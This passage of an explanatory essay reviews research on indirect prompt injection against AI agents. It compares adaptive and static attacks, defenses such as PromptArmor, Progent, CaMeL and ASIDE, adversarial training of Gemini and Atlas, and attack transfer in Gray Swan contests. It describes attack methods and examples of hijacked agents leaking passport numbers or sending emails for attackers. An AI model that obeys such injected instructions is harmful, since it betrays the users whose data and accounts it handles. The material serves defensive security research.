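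Users often don't specify exactly what they want an agent to do. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left to outside material. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user named the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as a to-do list. An attacker's instruction can look like another item on that list, which makes it hard to detect with a filter that looks for suspicious commands.

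Some attacks contain no instructions. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, placed false facts in documents that a model used to answer questions. This misled an undefended model 81% of the time. The attack still worked between 44% and 82% of the time against seven of the eight defenses they tested. The eighth cut the rate to 1%, but it also stopped the model from giving useful answers in the same test without any attack.

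### PromptArmor and the strength of its attacker

Some defenses have done well against adaptive attacks. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses a general-purpose language model to find injected instructions in incoming text, then deletes them before the agent reads the rest. The defense shares its name with the security firm that reported the Superhuman leak, but it comes from university researchers.

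With no defense, static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 54.5% of cases. None succeeded when GPT-4.1 checked the text, and 0.47% succeeded when GPT-4o did. Both models wrongly flagged less than 1% of harmless material.

Shi and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack using AgentVigil, a fuzzing tool that generates many variations of an attack and builds on the ones that work. After AgentVigil had tuned its attacks against PromptArmor, the best five together succeeded in only 0.34% of cases.

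But this attacker doesn't seem to have been very strong. The same five attacks succeeded in only 37% of cases when Shi and colleagues removed PromptArmor, compared with 70% for attacks that AgentVigil had tuned on undefended agents. So tuning against PromptArmor produced attacks that were weaker even without the defense, and they still failed to get past it. One likely reason is that AgentVigil learns from successful attacks, and it has few of them when nearly every attempt fails.

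Other tests suggest that stronger attackers were available. Ma and colleagues gave AgentVigil and four other attack methods the same number of attempts against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Their own method succeeded 52.4% of the time, while AgentVigil and the rest succeeded at most 23.1% of the time. They did not test PromptArmor.

Geng and colleagues tested PromptArmor against an attacker that changed its approach depending on whether the defense had caught its text or the model had ignored it. This attack succeeded 92% of the time on average. However, the model was small, and the tasks were ones like answering questions and summarizing documents. A static attack got past PromptArmor half the time in that setting, so the defense was already weak there before the attacker adapted. On AgentDojo, they found that a static attack succeeded 6% of the time with PromptArmor and 42%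 without it.

PromptArmor's low rates on agents are therefore good evidence that it stops static attacks, but weak evidence that it stops skilled ones. A better test would use the same agents and checking models as Shi and colleagues, but with an attacker that learns from its failures.

The evidence is better for defenses that limit what an agent can do. Progent, for example, restricts which tools an agent may use for a given request, so rewording an attack doesn't help much if the agent isn't allowed to take the action. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers reported that their own adaptive attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Developers have a reason to test their own defense leniently, but the strongest attack Ma and colleagues tried on Progent succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

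### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Defenders can reply that no real attacker gets 800 attempts and a live view of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic has made a similar point about its own tests. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources to find out whether each defense could be broken at all. That is a sensible test of whether a defense is secure in principle, but a company deciding whether to install one also needs to know how much effort it would take to break.

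In their data, the search typically needed 13 attempts when it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense. PIGuard raised that to 46 and stopped the attack completely in 29% of scenarios. An attacker who has to email every attempt to the same person might well give up before the 46th.

Another measure from the contest is the share of individual submissions that worked. On one task, MELON cut this from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 170 of them for an even chance of success, up from six. For GPT-5, though, MELON made no consistent difference on the same task.

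Those extra attempts cost little if software makes them. *SecPO* (2026) describes a way of training models to resist injection. The average successful attack took 109 attempts and cost $5.92 before the training, and took 227 attempts and cost $34.90 afterwards. This almost sixfold increase in cost could discourage someone who wants to place an advertisement in a summary, but it would discourage few attackers who expect to get into a company's files.

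A real attacker also sees less than the contestants did. Ma and colleagues therefore tested an attacker that didn't know which defense the agent used or what the user had asked. It could observe only its successes, such as a payment arriving, and had six rounds to improve each attack. On GPT-4o-mini, those rounds raised the success rate from 0% to 28% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. The limits on the attacker matter, but not enough to make static scores a safe guide.

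Attackers may not need to practice on the victim, because anyone can open an account with a public AI product, connect it to their own mailbox and test attacks there. Chester did something similar when he examined Claude Code's checks on his own computer. A bank's private agent is harder to practice on because an outsider can't easily get a copy or see what it does.

Researchers have published little about attackers' risk of detection. The tests above have no security team that might notice a run of failed attacks and close the attacker's account. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) covers a related problem, in which people copy a model by collecting its answers. It says that usage quotas, rate limits and monitoring restrict them, but also notes OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek sent its requests through other companies to avoid detection. Similar monitoring might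 catch an attacker who makes thousands of attempts from one account, but it would be less likely to catch one who needs only 50.

Attackers also need fewer attempts as their models improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 agents worked together on each attack and shared notes. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each Gemini model resisted the first 150 attempts.

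| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |

When the attacker could make 320 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in only 66% of scenarios, though it still did much better than older models. Anyone relying on Gemini 3.8 Flash would have become less safe when Gemini 4 Argon came out, even though their own system had not changed.

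These figures probably overstate the danger to Google's customers. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's protections outside the model and gave the attacker partial credit for getting close. The unwanted actions were also harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task, and a model might be more suspicious of a request to steal something. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those protections on, a weaker attacker limited to 25 attempts succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios.

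Kurakin and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in a public contest run by Gray Swan succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The contestants adapted those attacks to earlier models, so reusing them on a new model is a static test. A low success rate shows that the new model resists those attacks, but the same people might still succeed if they adapted their attacks to it.

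### What the tests show about point fixes

A filter trained on known attacks works much like a large collection of fixes for individual exploits. If a search can get past a whole filter in about 50 attempts, it can probably find a replacement for a single blocked sentence in fewer. Nasr and colleagues also found that the same types of attack worked with and without the prompting defenses, so attackers did not need new ideas to get past them.

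However, almost all of these tests leave the defense unchanged while the attacker improves. A real vendor that learns of an attack can block it, retrain the filter and close the attacker's account. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, no vendor blocked the best attack halfway through the search. The results therefore show that a defense that is never updated will eventually fail, but they don't show how well a vendor could do by updating it every week.

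Researchers could test this by blocking each successful attack, running the search again and counting the attempts it takes to find another. If the number stays at about 13, the fixes aren't making new attacks harder to find. If it climbs to 100 and then 1,000, attackers are running out of attacks that work, and even narrow fixes are worth making.

One of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments suggests that successful attacks share a few ideas that work in many scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of the time when the attacker started each scenario with no record of what had worked before. That fell to 5% when the attacker saved every successful strategy and reused it in later scenarios. A vendor that collected the same successes and blocked the ideas behind them, instead of the exact wording, might take away much of that advantage.

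The improvement between Gemini models is some evidence that updates can help. Against the same attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 3% of scenarios, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in 87%. But the newer models are also more capable in general, and Kurakin and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from training against earlier attacks.

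## Training models on the attacks that were found

Attackers can reword an injection faster than a vendor can block each wording. But if training a model or a classifier on one attack teaches it to handle similar ones, a single report could protect users against many attacks that nobody has written yet. This is the best argument for fixing exploits as they turn up.

### The training cycle

Researchers call the process adversarial training. A full cycle has five steps:

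1. Find attacks that take over the current model, using human testers, outside reports or an automated attacker.
2. Work out what the model should have done. For the bakery's newsletter, that is an ordinary summary of the mail, with the lunch orders left where they were. A classifier needs only a label, hostile or harmless.
3. Train the model or classifier on these examples, mixed with harmless ones so that it doesn't start rejecting useful material.
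4. Test the result on attacks that played no part in the training.
5. Search for new attacks on the updated model, and start again.

A model trained on an attack hidden in a bakery's newsletter can pass a test with the same newsletter just because it has learned to ignore instructions in text about bakeries. To rule this out, testers have to change something, such as the wording, the tool involved, the attacker's goal or the method that produced the attack. Experiments differ in what they changed, so a good result in one may be weak evidence of how a model would do in the others.

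### Learning from one example of a jailbreak

The idea did well in an experiment on jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly rather than keep trying to build a perfect defense. They adapted their defenses using as few as one successful example of each of six known strategies. They also used 1,000 imitations per strategy, which a language model wrote for various harmful requests.

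The best defense was a classifier that screened users' messages. After it was trained on one example per strategy, new attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions of them 93.6% less often. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose. Without the imitations, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with 1.3% when the classifier had all 1,000 imitations.

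Another defense was close to a blocklist. A language model wrote text patterns that matched each known attack and its imitations, and the system rejected any message that fit one. This also cut attacks using the same strategies more than 15-fold after one example, but it lost much more of its effect than the trained classifier did when the attacks changed, so training generalized better than pattern matching.

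But the altered attacks still closely resembled the originals. One strategy hides the request in a code. The training examples used a letter-shifting cipher or numbers, and the altered version used Morse code. Another strategy fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot misbehaving, and the altered version just had more of them. Peng and colleagues never tested the classifier on a whole strategy that was missing from its training examples. Their attackers also didn't revise their attacks after the classifier was updated, which a real attacker would do.

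They add that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm, because the developer then has time to react. That may be the case when someone needs a long series of answers from a jailbroken chatbot, but it is less true of an email agent, which can give away a password in one message.

### What training did for Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind applied the cycle to prompt injection when it developed Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and gives results for the model without Google's product-level protections.

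In a typical test, the conversation already contains the user's passport number, and the user asks Gemini to summarize the latest email. The attacker wrote that email, and the attack succeeds if Gemini sends the attacker the passport number. Since the attacker can't see the conversation, the same text has to work across many conversations. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, finding a text that usually worked cost less than $10.

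Shi and colleagues used three automated methods to search for attacks. Two, TAP and Actor Critic, write attacks in ordinary language, and the third, Beam Search, builds strings of seemingly random tokens. A fourth method used the results of these three to produce thousands more successful attacks for training. To get good responses for Gemini to learn from, Shi and colleagues ran the same conversations with a warning added to the prompt and kept the ones in which the attack failed.

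The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the training carried over to a tool it had not covered. The tests on Gemini 2.5 used new searches instead of just reusing the old attacks. The table gives the success rate of the best text each method found.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
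|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell by slightly more than half, from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues report this as a reduction of about 47%, but 47 is the drop in percentage points. Gemini 2.5 became very good at ignoring strings of random tokens, even with the calendar tool. It was much worse at ignoring plausible sentences, and the training made almost no difference to TAP's attack through the calendar. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best texts in both Gemini 2.5 scenarios, fewer than it needed on Gemini 2.0.

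Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks far better than new ones. Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned on Gemini 2.0, with five tools that the training had not covered. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. It fell much less when the attacker searched for new attacks. Shi and colleagues write that without the new searches they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

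A simpler defense did better than the training against TAP's calendar attack, the hardest case. It adds an instruction after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With this warning, the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, which had not been through the training. With both the training and the warning, the rate was 6.2%. But the warning would also get in the way of a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent, and Shi and colleagues suspect it works better in their simple tests than it would in real use.

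How much of the change came from the training is unclear. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and a model that follows instructions better can be easier to hijack, so the training may have helped more than the table suggests. But Shi and colleagues used the same search methods for training and testing, and they acknowledge that they can't measure the protection against other kinds of attack. They did show that the training need not make a model worse at ordinary work, a concern raised by earlier research.

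### An attacker trained to find new attacks

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. This model can test a draft attack in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and every action it took. It then revises the draft and tries again. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

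In one example, the attacking model put a hostile email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI says its attacker can direct an agent through tens or hundreds of steps and has found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it, giving priority to attacks that currently work. It also uses the results to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. In December 2025, OpenAI announced an update that gave all Atlas users a newly trained model. OpenAI can also use attacks by real criminals in the same process.

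This kind of variant analysis has an advantage over generating variations on reported attacks, because it doesn't have to start from a known exploit. But OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so it's unclear whether the retrained agent resists unfamiliar attacks or only the ones it has seen. OpenAI also didn't report whether its attacker takes longer to find a new class of attack after each round of training. The company doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved.

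### Why a thousand examples may teach only two lessons

An automated attacker can produce a huge number of training examples that are nearly all the same. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an attacker that earned a reward only when its attack succeeded. Once it found an attack that worked, it kept producing versions of it, and its examples ended up concentrated on two templates.

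He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on these examples together with older fixed attacks. The success rate of one family of attacks that the training had not covered then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They conclude that the training failed to generalize because it covered too few strategies. But the average success rate across all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of a fresh search for attacks fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The model's success on ordinary tasks with no attack also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

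The paper also compares static and adaptive attacks across seven defenses, only one of which relies on training the model. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack on each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. The gap was smaller on another model. Some of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 selected as vulnerable. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about training in particular.

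Their remedy was to reward the attacker for new ideas as well as for success. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and the attacker gets a bonus if a running dictionary of earlier strategies doesn't explain the new one well. He and colleagues then trained a new copy of the model on the attacks from each of five phases. With the bonus, the success rate of one kind of attack not seen in training fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. These trends support using the bonus, but the final rates differed by only five percentage points, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

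In another change that may have mattered more, He et al. taught the model to reason before each action about whether that action follows from the user's request. Adding this reasoning to the earlier training cut the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, and that of a fresh search for attacks from 40.0% to 27.5%. Checking against the user's request is useful because the attacker can't rewrite it, but it helps less when the user has asked the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. The complete method, RETA, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, though its developers designed the tests.

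Training examples can also have too little variety in what the attacker wants. Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, point out that a standard training set might contain a true-or-false question about whether a forecast is sunny, along with an injected instruction to multiply two numbers. The right answer is "True", and the attacker wants "98". A model can learn to reject "98" because it makes no sense as an answer to the question, without learning to ignore instructions in the data. A real attacker may want something much closer to the right answer, such as a recommendation for one product instead of another or, in the bakery's case, first place in the mail digest.

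Gong and colleagues therefore had a language model write injections whose answers were wrong but plausible, such as "False" in the weather example, and gave the closest ones more weight in training. On questions about scientific papers, static attacks on the resulting model succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 45% for Meta-SecAlign, an existing defense trained on fixed targets. Adaptive versions succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 56%. Searching for the most effective wording of each training attack would have taken more than 10,000 times as much compute as generating the examples this way.

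### Training the model's internal activity

Most adversarial training rewards the right output. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested a method that works on the model's internal activity instead. It runs the original model on a request without an injection and trains a new copy to have the same activity when the injection is present. The training tries to minimize the total of

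‖h_new(request with injection) − h_old(request alone)‖²

where h is the activity at one layer of the model and one token. The total covers every layer and usually about six tokens, the markers between the end of the input and the start of the answer. If the activity at that point is the same in both cases, the model should go on to answer as though the injection weren't there.

Shah and colleagues compared activation training with output training, using the same examples and five open models. On GPT-OSS-20B, output training did much better in one set of static tests, where attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against it and 29.6% against activation training. They then trained an attacker specifically against each defended model. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against activation training, so a developer choosing by the static score would have picked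 the weaker defense against trained attackers.

The advantage did not extend to every model. Output training did better on one of the other models but made it worse at its ordinary work, and neither method worked well on another. The tests also used single answers without tools, so they don't show how an agent would behave over a long task.

### Which attacks carry over to other models

A vendor could learn from attacks on its competitors' products if the same attacks work on its own. Two public contests run by Gray Swan have tested this on a large scale.

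The first contest, in March and April 2025, covered 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of those attempts got an agent to break its rules. Every model failed in every type of behavior the contest tested. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

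Some attacks could be reused with hardly any changes. One had a blank space for the harmful request, and it worked on 58% of the tested behaviors with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. Gray Swan and its partners selected 4,700 of the attacks for a benchmark called ART, and these also worked on models that had not been in the contest.

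*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor contest that used only indirect injections, with 13 models, 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, a successful attack also had to keep the agent from revealing in its answer that anything was wrong. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two contests had different rules, so the lower rates in the second don't show that agents had become safer.

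Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A vendor with a weak model could therefore learn a lot from attacks on a strong one, while a vendor with a strong model could not learn as much from attacks on a weak one. Participants could adapt attacks from one model to another during the contest, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

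They also found families of nearly identical attacks. The largest consisted of 63 attacks in which one participant told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. The family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Training against a template like that could be a broad fix that removes many attacks at once.

However, attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts until the contest ended. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because nobody retrained the models during the contest and participants could reuse a template that worked.

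More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack in either contest. In the second contest, the correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its attack success rate was −0.31. This suggests that more capable models are safer, but with only 13 models it could easily be chance. Within the Claude family, the larger models did better. Across companies, how a model was trained seemed to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

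Gemini 2.5 Pro's last place casts some doubt on adversarial training, since Google had used the method on the Gemini 2.5 family. The model was weakest when it operated a computer through screenshots, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, and Google's published tests had focused mostly on text. But it would have come last even without those scenarios. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of those attacks had been written against Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, so the comparison favors the newer model.

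### Results in recent system cards

Anthropic publishes injection results with its new models. The tests behind these examples differ, so the rows don't form a trend.

| Model | Attack | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | On an agent operating a computer, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
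| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | From the ART benchmark, in 19 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Adaptive, on a coding agent | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, which are the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. The Mythos Preview figure comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of that model's card, which also reports that the rate stayed near zero with 100 attempts. That is a strong result, but the ART attacks came from a contest held a year earlier, so it is better evidence about known attacks than about new ones.

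Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, took the 0.41% figure from the June card, which reported a rate of 2.09% for the older Claude Opus 4.8 on the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported 7.03% for Opus 4.8 with the same number of attempts, more than three times the earlier rate. Opus 4.8 itself presumably did not become more vulnerable in the seven weeks between the cards, so the attacker, the scenarios or the model's settings must have differed. Any of these can change a result as much as a round of training can.

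Readers of the same system card can also reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that researchers at CAISS described the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections (Simula is a research institute, not Google's attack generator of the same name). Both may be right, because the model could set a record on one test and fall behind a predecessor on another. Anthropic's card also placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its coding and computer-use safety tests.

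Google's agent-swarm experiments on Gemini 4 Argon are more informative than a single headline rate because the attacker kept improving. OpenAI's account of Atlas includes no comparable figure.

In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. Results like this get harder to interpret as more labs train on known attacks. After the second contest, Gray Swan and its partners gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open models. Labs have strong reason to train on these attacks, but if a later benchmark uses the same attacks or close relatives, a better score may show only that the model has learned to resist those types of attack.

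## What a root-cause fix would be for a language model

Training a model on known attacks makes it harder to hijack, but doesn't guarantee that it will resist the next attack. With a root-cause fix, the attacker's wording would no longer matter. Developers have come close to such a fix for two older classes of flaw, SQL injection and memory errors.

### How developers dealt with SQL injection and memory errors

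Parameterised queries stop SQL injection by keeping the visitor's text separate from the database command. If a shop's website looks up orders by customer name, the program sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database interprets the command before it fills in the blank. The database then treats anything the visitor types only as a name to search for, so this defence doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

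David C writes that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and that attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. Better defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. He fears companies will repeat this history by building language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

The Internet Explorer flaws that one group exploited four times were memory errors. These errors are common in C and C++, which leave much of memory management to the programmer. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most programs that could make them. Google now writes at least as much new Android code in Rust as in C++. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reported that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70%.

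Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines. Its older C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million. Google calls this a reduction of more than 1,000 times, although the two figures imply 5,000. The Rust rate is based on a single flaw, and researchers have had less time to examine the newer code, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

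The flaw was in code marked "unsafe", where Rust allows riskier operations. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way, so reviewers know where to look. Google fixed the flaw before release, and Android's memory allocator would have stopped anyone from exploiting it anyway.

Both fixes work because ordinary software, such as a database or a compiler, applies the same rule every time, whether or not anything looks hostile. Rust also saved Google's developers work. Their Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than their C++ changes, and the developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

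### Whether a model can have the same boundary

David C doubts that a language model can separate instructions from data as a database does. A database executes instructions and stores data, so developers can keep the two apart, but a model only predicts the next token. In his view, marking some text as data or training the model to rank its instructions imposes a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one.

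He suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model will always be at some risk of being tricked. He therefore thinks developers should limit what the model can do, and avoid using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

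Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove a version of this claim. They ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at how the model represents it internally. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical representations and 1 if their representations never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect judge would be wrong 5% of the time. In an ordinary model, the word "send" starts out with the same representation whether it comes from the user or from an email, so there is some overlap. Pant and colleagues conclude that a model that processes both kinds of text together can't guarantee perfect protection.

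The proof is narrower than that conclusion suggests. The overlap is certain only at the first step, before the model has taken context into account, and Pant and colleagues assume that it continues in later layers. Their definition of security also requires only that a model's decisions about actions stay the same when an attacker encodes the same message differently, so a model that obeyed every injected instruction in every encoding would meet it. The proof supports David C's doubts about guarantees, but it can't show how often attacks would succeed. It also doesn't apply to systems in which something outside the model authorizes each action.

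Prompt injection also differs from SQL injection because a database never needs to execute the data inserted into a query, whereas people do ask agents to work through a to-do list that arrived by email. Better technology wouldn't remove this difference, because even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would need a rule for when to follow instructions found in the data.

### Changing the model

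One group of remedies tries to build a boundary into the model itself. The most widely used is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks developer, user and tool messages. As *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines it, the model should choose a response that satisfies a lower-ranking instruction from among those the higher-ranking instructions allow. If there is none, it should ignore the lower-ranking instruction.

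Taken literally, this definition has a gap, because the hierarchy only settles conflicts between instructions and a careful attacker can avoid creating one. The bakery's request to come first in the mail digest doesn't conflict with the user's request for a summary, so by this definition the model should honor it unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids that.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the hierarchy. On a fixed set of prompt injections, the share it resisted rose from 44% to 100%. They also paid 127 people to attack the model and revise their attempts, mostly on tasks such as getting it to reveal a PIN. These people succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Adding a second model to check the answers lowered the rate to 7.1%. That is a large improvement, but following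 the hierarchy is still a learned tendency, and people can write prompts that overcome it.

*StruQ* (2024) describes structured queries, which borrow more directly from the fix for SQL injection. Ordinary code puts the developer's prompt and the outside data in separate parts of the input, and training teaches the model to follow only the prompt. The method did well against attacks written by hand, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later broke it in every scenario. The code controls only where the text goes in the input, so the defense still depends on how the model responds to that text.

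*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) also changes the model's design. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. ASIDE pairs up the numbers in each data token's embedding and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The word "send" in an email then has a different embedding from "send" in the user's request. The application decides which tokens to rotate based on where they came from, so an attacker can't change this by adding fake tags to the text.

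Zverev and colleagues trained six small models this way on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. The table gives the average success rates on four sets of indirect injections.

| Test set | Standard model | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks, familiar type | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, unfamiliar type | 45% | 36% |

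In one of the models, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy from the first layer. This weakens David C's argument a little, because a program that only predicts tokens can evidently represent the difference clearly. But the models still obeyed many of the injections, so a model can have the information it needs to identify text as data and still follow the instructions in it.

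Zverev and colleagues also embedded the injected text as instructions, and the model obeyed it nearly twice as often, so the rotation seems to cause the improvement. They tested single exchanges without tools and did not use attacks that adapted to ASIDE, so it is unclear how much the rotation would help a real agent.

| Approach | What the software enforces | What training only encourages |
|---|---|---|
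| Instruction hierarchy | Every message has a role | Obeying the higher role in a conflict |
| Structured queries | The prompt and the data are in separate parts | Following only the prompt |
| ASIDE | Data has different embeddings from instructions | Not acting on the data |

### Sending a document with CaMeL

Other researchers accept that the model will sometimes be fooled, so they restrict what can happen next. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described the best-known such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

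Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget to the colleague named in Monday's meeting notes, and that someone outside the company was able to edit those notes. A system like CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the colleague's address, finds the budget and sends it.
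2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. The budget's label says that only employees may read it, and the notes' label says that an outsider may have written them.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools. The address gets the same label as the notes.
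4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies the company's policy, which in this example requires that the recipient be allowed to read the document. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

If the outsider has added an instruction to send the payroll file as well, the file isn't sent, because the program has no step for it. If the outsider tricks the quarantined model into returning an outside address, the policy stops the budget from being sent there. But if the notes name the wrong employee, and that employee is allowed to read the budget, the email goes to the wrong person. A stricter policy could require the user's approval whenever an address comes from text that outsiders can edit, but the user would then have to confirm every such request.

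The program works much like a parameterised query, in that the privileged model writes the command and the notes fill in a blank. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains how this differs from a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email can't stop a hijacked agent from putting private data in a plausible message, while CaMeL checks where the contents of each message came from. The paper also points out that CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

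*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, a June 2026 survey by the security startup LaunchSafe, reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the injections CaMeL was designed to prevent succeeded. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which makes it more expensive to run.

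### FIDES and the design patterns

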